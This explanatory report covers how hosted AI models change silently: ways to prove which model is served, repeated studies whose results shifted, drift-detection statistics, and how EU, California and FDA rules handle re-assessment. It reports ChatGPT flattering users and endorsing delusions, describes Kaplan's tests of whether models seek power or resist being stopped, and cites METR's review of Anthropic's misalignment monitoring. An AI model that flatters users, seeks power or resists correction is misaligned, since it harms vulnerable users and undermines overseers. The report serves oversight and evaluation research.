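
Providers could instead prove which model they used, but none does so at present. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found no way to confirm that the model behind any developer's API is the one in its safety report. Most of the nine publish detailed test results, but they don't link those results to the running system. Among hosts, Replicate comes closest. It identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's contents, so any alteration would change the code. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later check that the host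 is serving an identical version. A hash is more useful for this than a date in a model's name, but the user still has to trust Replicate to run the version whose hash it displays.

Special hardware can remove part of that need for trust. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a setup in which the provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The chip records which weights and settings it has loaded and signs every answer with a key tied to that record, so any change to them shows up in the signature. The protection fails if the provider controls the whole system that issues and checks the signatures. Running this at commercial scale would also take a good deal of engineering.

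Cryptographic proofs don't depend on trusted chips. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a procedure in which the provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. An auditor then sends a question, receives an answer with a proof, and accepts the answer only if the proof matches the commitment. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it also keeps the weights secret.

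The obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs of inference is speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards. The paper's own protocol takes milliseconds, but its proofs are larger (about 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes), and it replaces the usual cryptographic guarantees with an assumption about how distinguishable models are. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still classed zero-knowledge proofs of inference as requiring research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them. Work aimed at commercial APIs continues, including *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a November design that requires the provider to commit to its weights before it learns what any proof will check.

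Slow proofs could still be useful, because an auditor doesn't need one for every answer. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests, and the auditor picks 30 past answers at random and demands proof of each. The chance that all 30 came from the right model is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the auditor would catch the provider about 96% of the time. This would hold however closely the cheaper model resembled the promised one, as long as the provider couldn't tell in advance which answers it would have to prove. API-TAIL did at least that well with 200 requests in 9 of its 16 settings, but its success depended on which model the host had substituted.

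A proof covers only what the provider has committed to. A proof of the weights alone would have remained valid throughout the weeks when Claude Code was discarding its earlier reasoning, and when somebody altered Grok's instructions in May 2025. To rule out such changes, the commitment would also have to include the system prompt, filters, router and harness, which providers revise much more often than they retrain a model.

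## Tests repeated in 2026 that gave different results

Researchers also discover changes without monitoring for them, when they repeat an old test and get a different result. Three papers report such cases. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT's models respond to a user who is becoming delusional. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured biases in answers to moral dilemmas. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studied agents that learn from another model's judgments.

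| | Kirgis and colleagues | Huang | Liu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name called | gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias | claude-sonnet-4-6, a snapshot | gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a snapshot |
| Dates | Mid-August and early October 2025 | June and August 2026 | May and June 2026 |
| Sample | 14 conversations of 20 turns each time | 768 matched trials | 8 runs each time |
| First result | About ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour | Order bias −0.176, yes/no bias −0.273, reasoning in 59% of low-effort runs | Average effect of 1.176 |
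| Second result | The reverse | Order bias −0.091, yes/no bias −0.273, no reasoning at low effort, two items newly refused | Exactly 0 in every run |
| Author's explanation | An update to the model | An unidentified change in how Anthropic serves the model | A silent update by OpenAI |

A provider's update is only one possible cause of a different result. The tester's program may have failed, a company that relays requests to the provider may have changed something, or the results may differ by chance.

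### A reversal that matches OpenAI's own figures

Kirgis and colleagues used Spiral-Bench, a benchmark by their co-author Sam Paech. The open-weight model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily led person and talks with the tested model for 20 turns. In one conversation, the user has slept for two hours and believes that lifts stop at whichever floor they think of. GPT-5 marks each harmful behaviour in the replies, such as flattery or support for a delusion, and each helpful one, such as disagreement or advice to seek help. It rates the strength of each from 1 to 3. The August results came from the benchmark's original run, and in October the researchers repeated 14 of its 30 conversations. The ratio of harmful to helpful behaviour was about 10 to 1 in August and roughly 1 to 10 in October.

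Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a shift that large. A change in Kimi K2 or the judge is also unlikely to explain it, because the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT got roughly the same result from the same procedure in both months.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published test results from before and after its 3 October update, which improved how ChatGPT's default model handles distress. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on difficult conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on a set about emotional reliance. OpenAI's documentation describes gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to the snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, so the alias almost certainly moved to the new version between the two tests. Only the date remains uncertain, because "early October" could include the first two days of the month,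 when a conversation would have reached an older version.

The model's name stayed the same when its behaviour changed, but its version did not, contrary to what Kirgis and colleagues write. The August scores probably described the August model fairly, but they became misleading when people applied them to whatever the alias pointed to later. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the attention paid to safety benchmarks is "practically for naught".

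The size of the reversal also depends on the grader and on how people access the model. Human graders also scored the October conversations and found about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour through the API, well short of tenfold. In the ChatGPT app, the ratio was about 1.4. Nobody had run the August test in the app, so the study doesn't show how much the behaviour ordinary users saw had changed.

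### Measurements that stayed the same

GPT-4o's steady result was useful because it ruled out causes that would have affected both models. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) had a similar control when it tested how far Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, the same prompt produced scores that were all between 70 and 75. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times. This points to a change in xAI's web product rather than in the test or the underlying model. The paper suggests that the system prompt changed, because on 7 November Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's instructions. That is plausible, but the post doesn't show that xAI made the update between the two tests.

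*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a test that put the same political questions to Claude Sonnet 5 in the chat app every day for about a month from mid-September 2026. As a control, the researchers also asked each day for the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered the end of August. On those six days its comments averaged 82.5 in length, compared with 71.0 on the other days, and it rated proposed reforms lower, at 3.41 compared with 3.67. The researchers compared these six days with all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29, and very few gave differences as large.

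A model's stated cutoff is unreliable evidence of which model it is, but here the stated cutoff and the other answers changed together and then changed back, so Anthropic was very probably serving a different model or configuration in the app. The new version, Sonnet 5.5, does not explain the change, because it reported a cutoff of June 2026 when it appeared in the app on 28 September. A different system prompt alone might have caused the change.

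Huang's study measured two biases, each on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Order bias is how much an answer depends on which option comes first, and yes/no bias is how much it depends on whether the question asks if the model approves of an action or opposes it. With reasoning switched off, Sonnet 4.6's order bias roughly halved between June and August, while its yes/no bias, which served as the control, was identical to three decimal places. Averaging the two would have made the change look smaller and hidden which bias had changed.

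At the same low-effort setting, the model also went from reasoning in 59% of runs in June to none by August. If the true rate had still been 59%, the chance of even 20 independent runs in a row without reasoning would have been about 1 in 55 million. When Huang raised the setting to maximum, the model reasoned in every run, producing about 80% as much reasoning as in June. Huang warns that the runs at the higher setting aren't a repeat of the June test, because the configuration is different.

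The two newly refused items were dilemmas about a vet. Sonnet 4.6's refusals depended on its reasoning setting as well as the date. In Huang's main collection, it refused at least 471 of 480 requests about these dilemmas with reasoning off and about as many at low effort, but none of 480 with a fixed reasoning budget. A researcher who changed that setting between the two dates could have missed the new refusals.

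Some of these results are more likely than others to be due to chance. The estimate for the order bias rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, and Huang describes it as imprecise, although two larger comparisons found falls of 41% to 48%. To gauge ordinary variation, Huang sent identical prompts to two other Claude models two to four weeks apart, and 97.5% and 98.8% of the answers agreed. The same check on GPT-5.6 Luna found only 85.6% agreement within two weeks, so the normal level of disagreement has to be measured for each model.

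Another possible cause is the way Huang reached the model. The June and August trials went through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own text to each request. Huang found that this text had stayed the same apart from dates and version numbers. Sonnet 4.6 also skipped reasoning on 96.5% of low-effort calls in the main collection, which used direct API requests, so the later behaviour wasn't limited to the program. There are no direct requests from June for comparison. But if an update to the program had changed how it passed on the effort setting, that would still be a change by the provider.

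Anthropic's promise about fixed identifiers doesn't cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. A new classifier could explain the refusals, but it is harder to see how it would stop the reasoning or halve the order bias. Huang found no notice of these changes and doesn't claim to know what caused them.

### An effect that vanished and then came back

In Liu's experiment, an agent built on the model DeepSeek-chat chooses among 11 strategies, each a short instruction such as "solve step by step". Each strategy's weight is the probability that the agent will choose it. In every round, GPT-4o compares the agent's answer with one from a fixed strategy. A win raises the chosen strategy's weight by 8% and a loss lowers it by 4%. The agent practises on text tasks, on visual tasks described in words, and on each kind after the other.

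The main measure is how much practice on one kind of task changes the weights that the agent later learns on another:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{A\to B} - w_B\rVert}{\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

Here *w*_B is the list of weights after practice on task B alone, and *w*_{A→B} is the list after practice on A and then B. If the earlier practice makes no difference, the two lists are the same and *γ* is 0. In May 2026, *γ* averaged 1.176 over eight runs when text came first, ranging from 0.738 to 1.741. In June all eight runs gave exactly 0. Liu called a silent model update "the only plausible explanation".

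The sample is small, but something did change between May and June. Only 2 of the 12,870 ways of dividing the 16 results into two groups of eight separate them as completely as dividing them by month does. The bigger weakness is that all eight June runs used the same code and the same intermediary, a company called api2d, so one fault in either could have spoiled them all. The statistics can't distinguish such a fault from an update by OpenAI.

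The exact zeros probably mean that GPT-4o's verdicts never reached the agent. A follow-up paper, *Mapping the Evaluation Frontier* (Liu, 2026), reports that the June runs had perfectly uniform weights, so all 11 strategies were still equally likely after 30 rounds. By the rule above, any win or loss should have changed a weight. In Liu's own baseline, a judge that chose winners at random produced weights that varied by about 72% of their average. The intermediary might have returned errors or empty replies, or Liu's program might have failed to read the verdicts. A changed default could have had the same effect, for example by cutting off replies before the verdict. Liu acknowledges that the judgments may have been absent and recommends measuring again.

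The program is a plausible cause because exact zeros were also common with other judges. They appeared in 97% of 30 runs in which DeepSeek judged its own answers, and in 83% of 30 runs with Alibaba's qwen-plus. In a separate calibration test, GPT-4o left the weights uniform and scored zero for accuracy. Liu excluded that result as a data artifact, but took uniform weights in the main experiment as evidence of a new model.

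A rerun on 27 June casts the most doubt on the silent-update explanation. Liu called the same snapshot through another intermediary, DMXAPI, and the effect returned. It averaged 1.254 over five runs with the original learning rule and 1.007 over five with a variant that had also given zeros earlier in June. If OpenAI had permanently changed the snapshot, these runs should have given zeros. A fault in the earlier June runs is a simpler explanation, though OpenAI could have reversed an update before the rerun, or the two intermediaries could have reached different versions.

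The papers' records of this rerun conflict. The first paper lists the DMXAPI test as a completed replication on the official API, then says in its limitations that nobody attempted one. The follow-up gives the effect for DMXAPI as zero in ten runs, where the first paper had reported a strong effect. Until Liu resolves this conflict, the rerun itself is uncertain. The monitors who found no change in this snapshot in 2025 can't help resolve it, because they had stopped watching months earlier.

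Intermediaries need separate checks. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) tested 35 combinations of intermediary and model twice, 11 to 18 days apart, and collected fresh answers from the official API on the same days. According to the paper, even with those reference answers, a different verdict the second time doesn't prove that the intermediary had switched models. The study hadn't compared the official API with itself, so it had no measure of how often verdicts change by chance.

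### How small a change a test can detect

The same request often gets different answers, even on the same day. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment* (2026) sent the same prompts repeatedly to 14 commercial deployments, and 12 of them changed at least one label. Claude Haiku 4.5, accessed through Anthropic's API, changed labels on 4 of 70 prompts, even at temperature zero and without reasoning.

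A few repeats may not show how much a model's scores vary between runs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reran a test of Claude Opus 5 between 30 September and 1 October 2026. The prompts, the reported model identifier and the command-line program had not changed, but the score fell by more than the spread of three earlier runs. Scores for two other Claude models barely changed, with Opus 4.8 going from 7 to 9 and Sonnet 5.5 from 28 to 27. The paper concludes that either Anthropic changed Opus 5 or the model varies more than three runs had shown. This caution is justified because, even if the model had not changed, the last of four runs would be the lowest one time in four, and three runs give little indication of how far below the others it might fall.

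*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which Jerry Kaplan of Stanford published in October 2026, sets out to measure this variation before looking for changes. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, and tests three of them. Thirty questions ask whether the model would seek more resources or power than its task needs, and another thirty ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A second model labels each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the difference in the percentage of aligned answers between two versions of the tested model.

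In the null test, each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. Nothing changed between the two samples, so the true difference was zero. On the questions about power and resources, the measured differences were typically about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. This shows that the confidence intervals are about the right width.

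Those estimates then determine the smallest drift that the test can reliably detect:

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84)\times \text{standard error} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a test to detect a drift 80% of the time, the true drift must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. In one comparison on power and resources, the standard error was about 1.1 points, so the smallest drift the test could detect at that rate was 3.2 points. On harmful requests, the minimum was between 11 and 23 points. Halving the minimum takes four times as many questions, because the standard error falls with the square root of their number.

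Repeating the questions in one session would not capture every source of variation. Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different server instances and got results up to about 3 points apart, nearly as large as the smallest difference the most sensitive comparisons could detect. Requests to a hosted model may reach different machines from one week to the next, so an outside tester should repeat the null test on several days.

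To check that the test could find real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers about power and resources, compared with a model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
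| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice looked almost unchanged with reasoning on, but it gave aligned answers far less often with reasoning off. A provider that reduces reasoning could therefore expose a tendency that an earlier safety test missed, even without changing the weights. Sonnet 4.6's lost reasoning might matter for this reason, but it can't explain the smaller order bias, because Huang measured that with reasoning off both times. Kaplan deliberately induced the drift in two small models and did not test a provider's update, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a large hosted model.

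### Which cases establish a change, and what was missing

The evidence of a change by the provider is strongest for gpt-5-chat-latest, because OpenAI confirmed an update that matches the difference in results and happened at about the right time. For Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Grok's website, a change by the provider is very likely, but outsiders don't know which part changed. The lower Opus 5 score and Liu's GPT-4o result are failed replications with no clear cause, though the evidence suggests that OpenAI did not cause the GPT-4o difference.

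Different records would have settled these cases, and for gpt-5-chat-latest the exact date of each conversation would be enough. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked the same predictions about materials for 18 months, during which GPT-4o's error varied by up to 43%. The researchers had dated their results, so they could match the largest shift to a change of endpoint on 20 November 2024. They call that update undocumented, yet cite OpenAI as their source for it.

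Huang needed direct API requests from June, with the full settings of each. For Opus 5, the researchers needed more runs on both occasions, preferably spread over several days.

Fixed control questions would have helped in every case if the testers had asked them several times on each date. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, used such questions at temperature zero. With them, the researchers found within hours that the provider had restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like theirs. They also published the logs, so others can check when this happened.

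Liu did not keep GPT-4o's raw replies, the records Liu most needed. Even one from the failed June runs might have shown whether GPT-4o returned a verdict, an error message or nothing. Liu did not keep the May weights either, so nobody can check how the agent's strategies differed before the supposed update. Liu can still repeat the experiment on OpenAI's own API until the snapshot shuts down in January 2027, at a cost of about a dollar per run by Liu's figures.

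## When the law requires a changed model to be assessed again

The researchers who repeated their tests in 2026 did so by choice. Some laws require a company to reassess a system after changing it, but only if the change crosses a threshold. These laws define the threshold differently, and mostly leave the company to judge first whether a change has crossed it.

A provider might retrain the model behind a general chatbot to make it warmer. The name, tools and scores on tests of dangerous skills could stay the same while the model agrees with users more. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was a change of this kind. Most of the rules below did not apply then, so this section compares what they would require of a similar update today.

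### The EU AI Act and "substantial modification"

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and others are used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker (the "provider" in the Act) carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

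Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed it. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even when the only user is the customer who already has the system (European Commission, *Article 43*). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, examines what this definition could mean for ordinary updates.

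The Act exempts planned changes in two places. Article 43(4) covers systems that continue to learn after release, provided the maker fixed the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Providers of hosted language models mostly retrain them and then release a new version, so the wider wording of Article 3(23) matters more for these models. It exempts any change foreseen in the first assessment. A maker that planned to retrain a hiring tool every year on fresh applications, within stated limits on accuracy, could probably do so without a new assessment. CERRE points out that makers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to write the first assessment.

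The Act is less clear about how large an effect a change must have. Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected", but the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers a change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. A recital can't override an article, so the narrower wording should prevail, but a cautious maker might follow the recital. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96*. In June 2026 CERRE described them as forthcoming and recommended that they list changes that do and don't qualify. Its suggested categories include revised system prompts and reconfigured filters as well as retraining, so they would cover much of what a provider can change without changing a model's name.

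For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the maker carries out the new conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. CERRE adds that, under the EU's general guide to product rules, the maker need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

None of these requirements is binding yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason was the lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, covering quality management, had been published, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

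Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Recital 177 of the Act treats such changes as equivalent in substance to substantial modifications. A company therefore has a reason to launch before the rules apply and then avoid any update that might look significant, including one that would make the product safer.

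These rules don't cover the warmer chatbot. A general assistant isn't high-risk just because somebody could use it to rank job applicants, so it never had a conformity assessment to reopen. CERRE sees this lack of a baseline as a basic difficulty in applying the idea of substantial modification to general-purpose systems.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models themselves. Its duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

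The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Signatories run light, often automated tests at trigger points they choose, which can be a date, an amount of training, a stage of development or a change in who has access. They also carry out a full risk assessment before release and repeat it under conditions set out in Measure 7.6.

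A developer has to assess a changed model again mainly when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. Such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities or "propensities" (what it tends to do), for instance through further training. If the developer made the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment and update its safety report before releasing the new version. It also has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. It doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

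Of the four legal regimes, the Code comes closest to covering the warmer chatbot, because a model that agrees with people more has changed its propensities even if it has gained no skill. But the change must also weaken the developer's case about systemic risk. The Code names four such risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Flattery has some bearing on manipulation when hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot. A developer could reply that the Code means strategic attempts to distort people's beliefs, which an overly agreeable chatbot isn't making. The developer first decides whether the change meets this test, and the AI Office can disagree. Users might hear nothing either way, since the full report goes to the Office, not the public.

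### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report on its website before or when it deploys a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

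The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer could lawfully choose a criterion that excludes all changes of tone, but outsiders can read the criterion, object to it, and check later updates against it.

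SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of the harm a flattering chatbot might do. It covers only single incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in thousands of separate conversations could do a lot of harm in total without any one incident coming near either threshold.

A company can meet the California and EU rules with one document. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on both sets of rules for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which includes a section on updating model reports. However, the Code can require a new risk assessment, while SB 53 requires the developer to publish information and leaves the testing behind it largely to the developer's framework.

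### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a cleared medical device must ordinarily apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new application.

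The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- A description of the modifications. It lists the specific changes the maker intends, and whether they will reach every device or only some.
- A modification protocol. This covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it against limits set in advance, release it and inform users.
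- An impact assessment. It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new kinds of scanner, provided that the program still finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. Under the plan, the maker could release a retrained version that finds 94%, but not one that finds 91%. Teaching the program to look for pneumonia as well would need a new application, whatever the test results, because the plan doesn't cover it.

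Such plans suit narrow tasks, where the maker can say in advance what a bad update would look like. A goal such as "make the answers warmer" is much harder to turn into a test with a limit. If nobody thinks of sycophancy when writing the plan, a flattering version can pass every test in it. The requirement to consider changes in combination is still a strength, since each part of OpenAI's April 2025 update had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

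A general chatbot isn't normally a medical device, so the FDA's rules would not apply to a change in its tone. They would apply to a diagnostic product that another company built on the same model.

### When a supplier changes the model inside a product

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that sends CVs to a hosted model through an API. CERRE concludes, in a similar example, that such a company takes on the Act's duties for a high-risk system because it has given a general model a high-risk purpose. The company assesses the tool while the API's alias points to one version of the model, and the supplier later moves the alias to another. The tool now ranks applicants differently, although its own code hasn't changed.

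Article 3(23) refers to a change to the system without specifying who makes it, so the company should treat the supplier's update as a change to its own product. Whether the update is substantial depends on its effect and on what the first assessment anticipated. CERRE reaches the same conclusion about a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer one and significantly alters the tool's accuracy.

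The hiring company might argue that the duty should fall on the supplier, since Article 25 makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. That argument seems unlikely to succeed against a supplier that updates one model for all its customers and may not know that the hiring tool exists. CERRE notes that a supplier with many customers can hardly monitor every use of its API. If the argument failed, the hiring company would be responsible for a change it did not make or choose.

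The Act gives the product maker some rights to information:

- Developers of general-purpose models must keep their documentation up to date and provide relevant information to companies that build on them. The Code's transparency chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), turns this into a specific commitment. It has value as a record, but up-to-date documentation isn't advance notice, and a change of tone might not alter anything in it.
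- Under Article 25(4), the product maker and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. The 2026 amendment names AI models explicitly and adds fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Like the other high-risk rules, it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.
- Article 25(2) covers a company that turns somebody else's system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can avoid this by clearly stating that customers may not put its system to high-risk use. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a supplier would still owe the help required by Article 25(4).

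None of these provisions expressly requires a supplier to warn the product maker before an update, and CERRE describes the Act as largely silent on how companies should notify each other of modifications. A product maker could ask for the written agreement to include a fixed snapshot, a minimum notice period before any change, and a period in which both versions remain available for comparison. A small customer on standard terms has little power to insist on these, although the supplier also risks a fine if there is no adequate agreement.

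American device makers can cite a more specific rule. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Where applicable, the standard calls for a written agreement that a supplier will notify the buyer before making changes that affect whether its product meets the buyer's requirements. Using a hosted model through a moving alias would be hard to reconcile with such an agreement.

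A fixed snapshot is safer, but only until the provider retires it. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary clearance within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant, and Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a model. If the replacement needs a new clearance, a device maker that starts work on the day of the notice could lose the old model before it has permission to use the new one.

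### Company frameworks, a dated review and the White House accord

The leading developers have also written their own rules for re-testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. It covers incremental updates only when they cause an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic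 and Google DeepMind have since revised their documents.

Most of these triggers depend on capability or computing power. A new personality needs little of either, so the warmer chatbot would not set them off. Triggers based on time are cruder, but they work even if nobody notices that an update was important, and they also cover the combined effect of many small updates.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) illustrates how long such an assessment can hold. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims the company did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR also called the report "far from adequate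 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A more capable model could undermine the conclusion METR agreed with, even if Anthropic trained it in the same way and kept every safeguard. A model with a warmer personality but no new skills probably would not, because METR's agreement did not rest mainly on the models' good behaviour. The review came out three months after the date it described, so a reader in December needs to ask how much more capable Anthropic's models have become since July.

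Anthropic also withheld examples from the public version of the report. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had suggested, and it was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

Outside scrutiny may soon become more regular. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first audits may begin without common standards.

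Neither deadline requires a company to have an updated model audited again. But an auditor who examines internal controls could check how a company decides which updates need testing, and whether it follows its own rules. Those checks would give more information about the next silent update than a single test of the current model would.

### The warmer chatbot under each regime

| Regime | Notice | Re-testing |
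| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general chatbot | Neither | Neither |
| EU AI Act, hiring tool built on the model (from December 2027) | To the product maker, if the supply agreement provides for it | New conformity assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report to the AI Office if the change undermines the case on systemic risk | Light tests at the developer's trigger points; full reassessment on the same condition as the report |
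| California's SB 53 | Public report if the developer's own criteria class the model as substantially modified | Only what the developer's framework promises |
| FDA, general chatbot | Neither | Neither |
| FDA, medical device built on the model | New application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no authorised plan covers it | The tests in the plan, or those needed to judge the change and support an application |
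| Developers' own frameworks | None to users | Full tests only after a marked rise in capability or, in some versions, a set period |
| White House accord | None announced | None announced |

A change to the chatbot would probably lead to light testing under the Code and no notice to users. OpenAI's short-lived promise to announce every change to ChatGPT's models went further than any of these rules. The legal duties are much stronger for the hiring tool and the medical device, even though all three products could use the same weights.

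### Should small changes be exempt?

The best argument for a threshold is that some updates are urgent. If OpenAI had needed a fresh certificate before it edited GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025, people would have used the flattering version for longer. The EU's definition raises this concern because a change that improves a model can also affect compliance. The law could let a company make an urgent fix before assessing it, and return to a previously assessed version without a new assessment.

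Hosted models change so often that the cost of fully certifying every update would either stop most updates or turn the assessments into a formality. CERRE warns that a very broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported the series of papers or gave input to it, would benefit from a lighter rule. CERRE states that the companies bear no responsibility for the contents, and their interest does not affect the point about safety fixes.

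One argument against thresholds is that a seemingly small change can have a large effect, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. This is a particular problem for thresholds based on computing power. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes about a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much computing power was used to train one of the most capable models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that few modifications are likely to reach this level. Kaplan's fine-tuning experiment and the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt show that much smaller changes can matter.

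A change that is harmless in one product can also cause harm in another that depends on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's maker recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system then receives scores outside the range its maker tested and may miss patients who are getting worse, even though neither maker has made a substantial modification.

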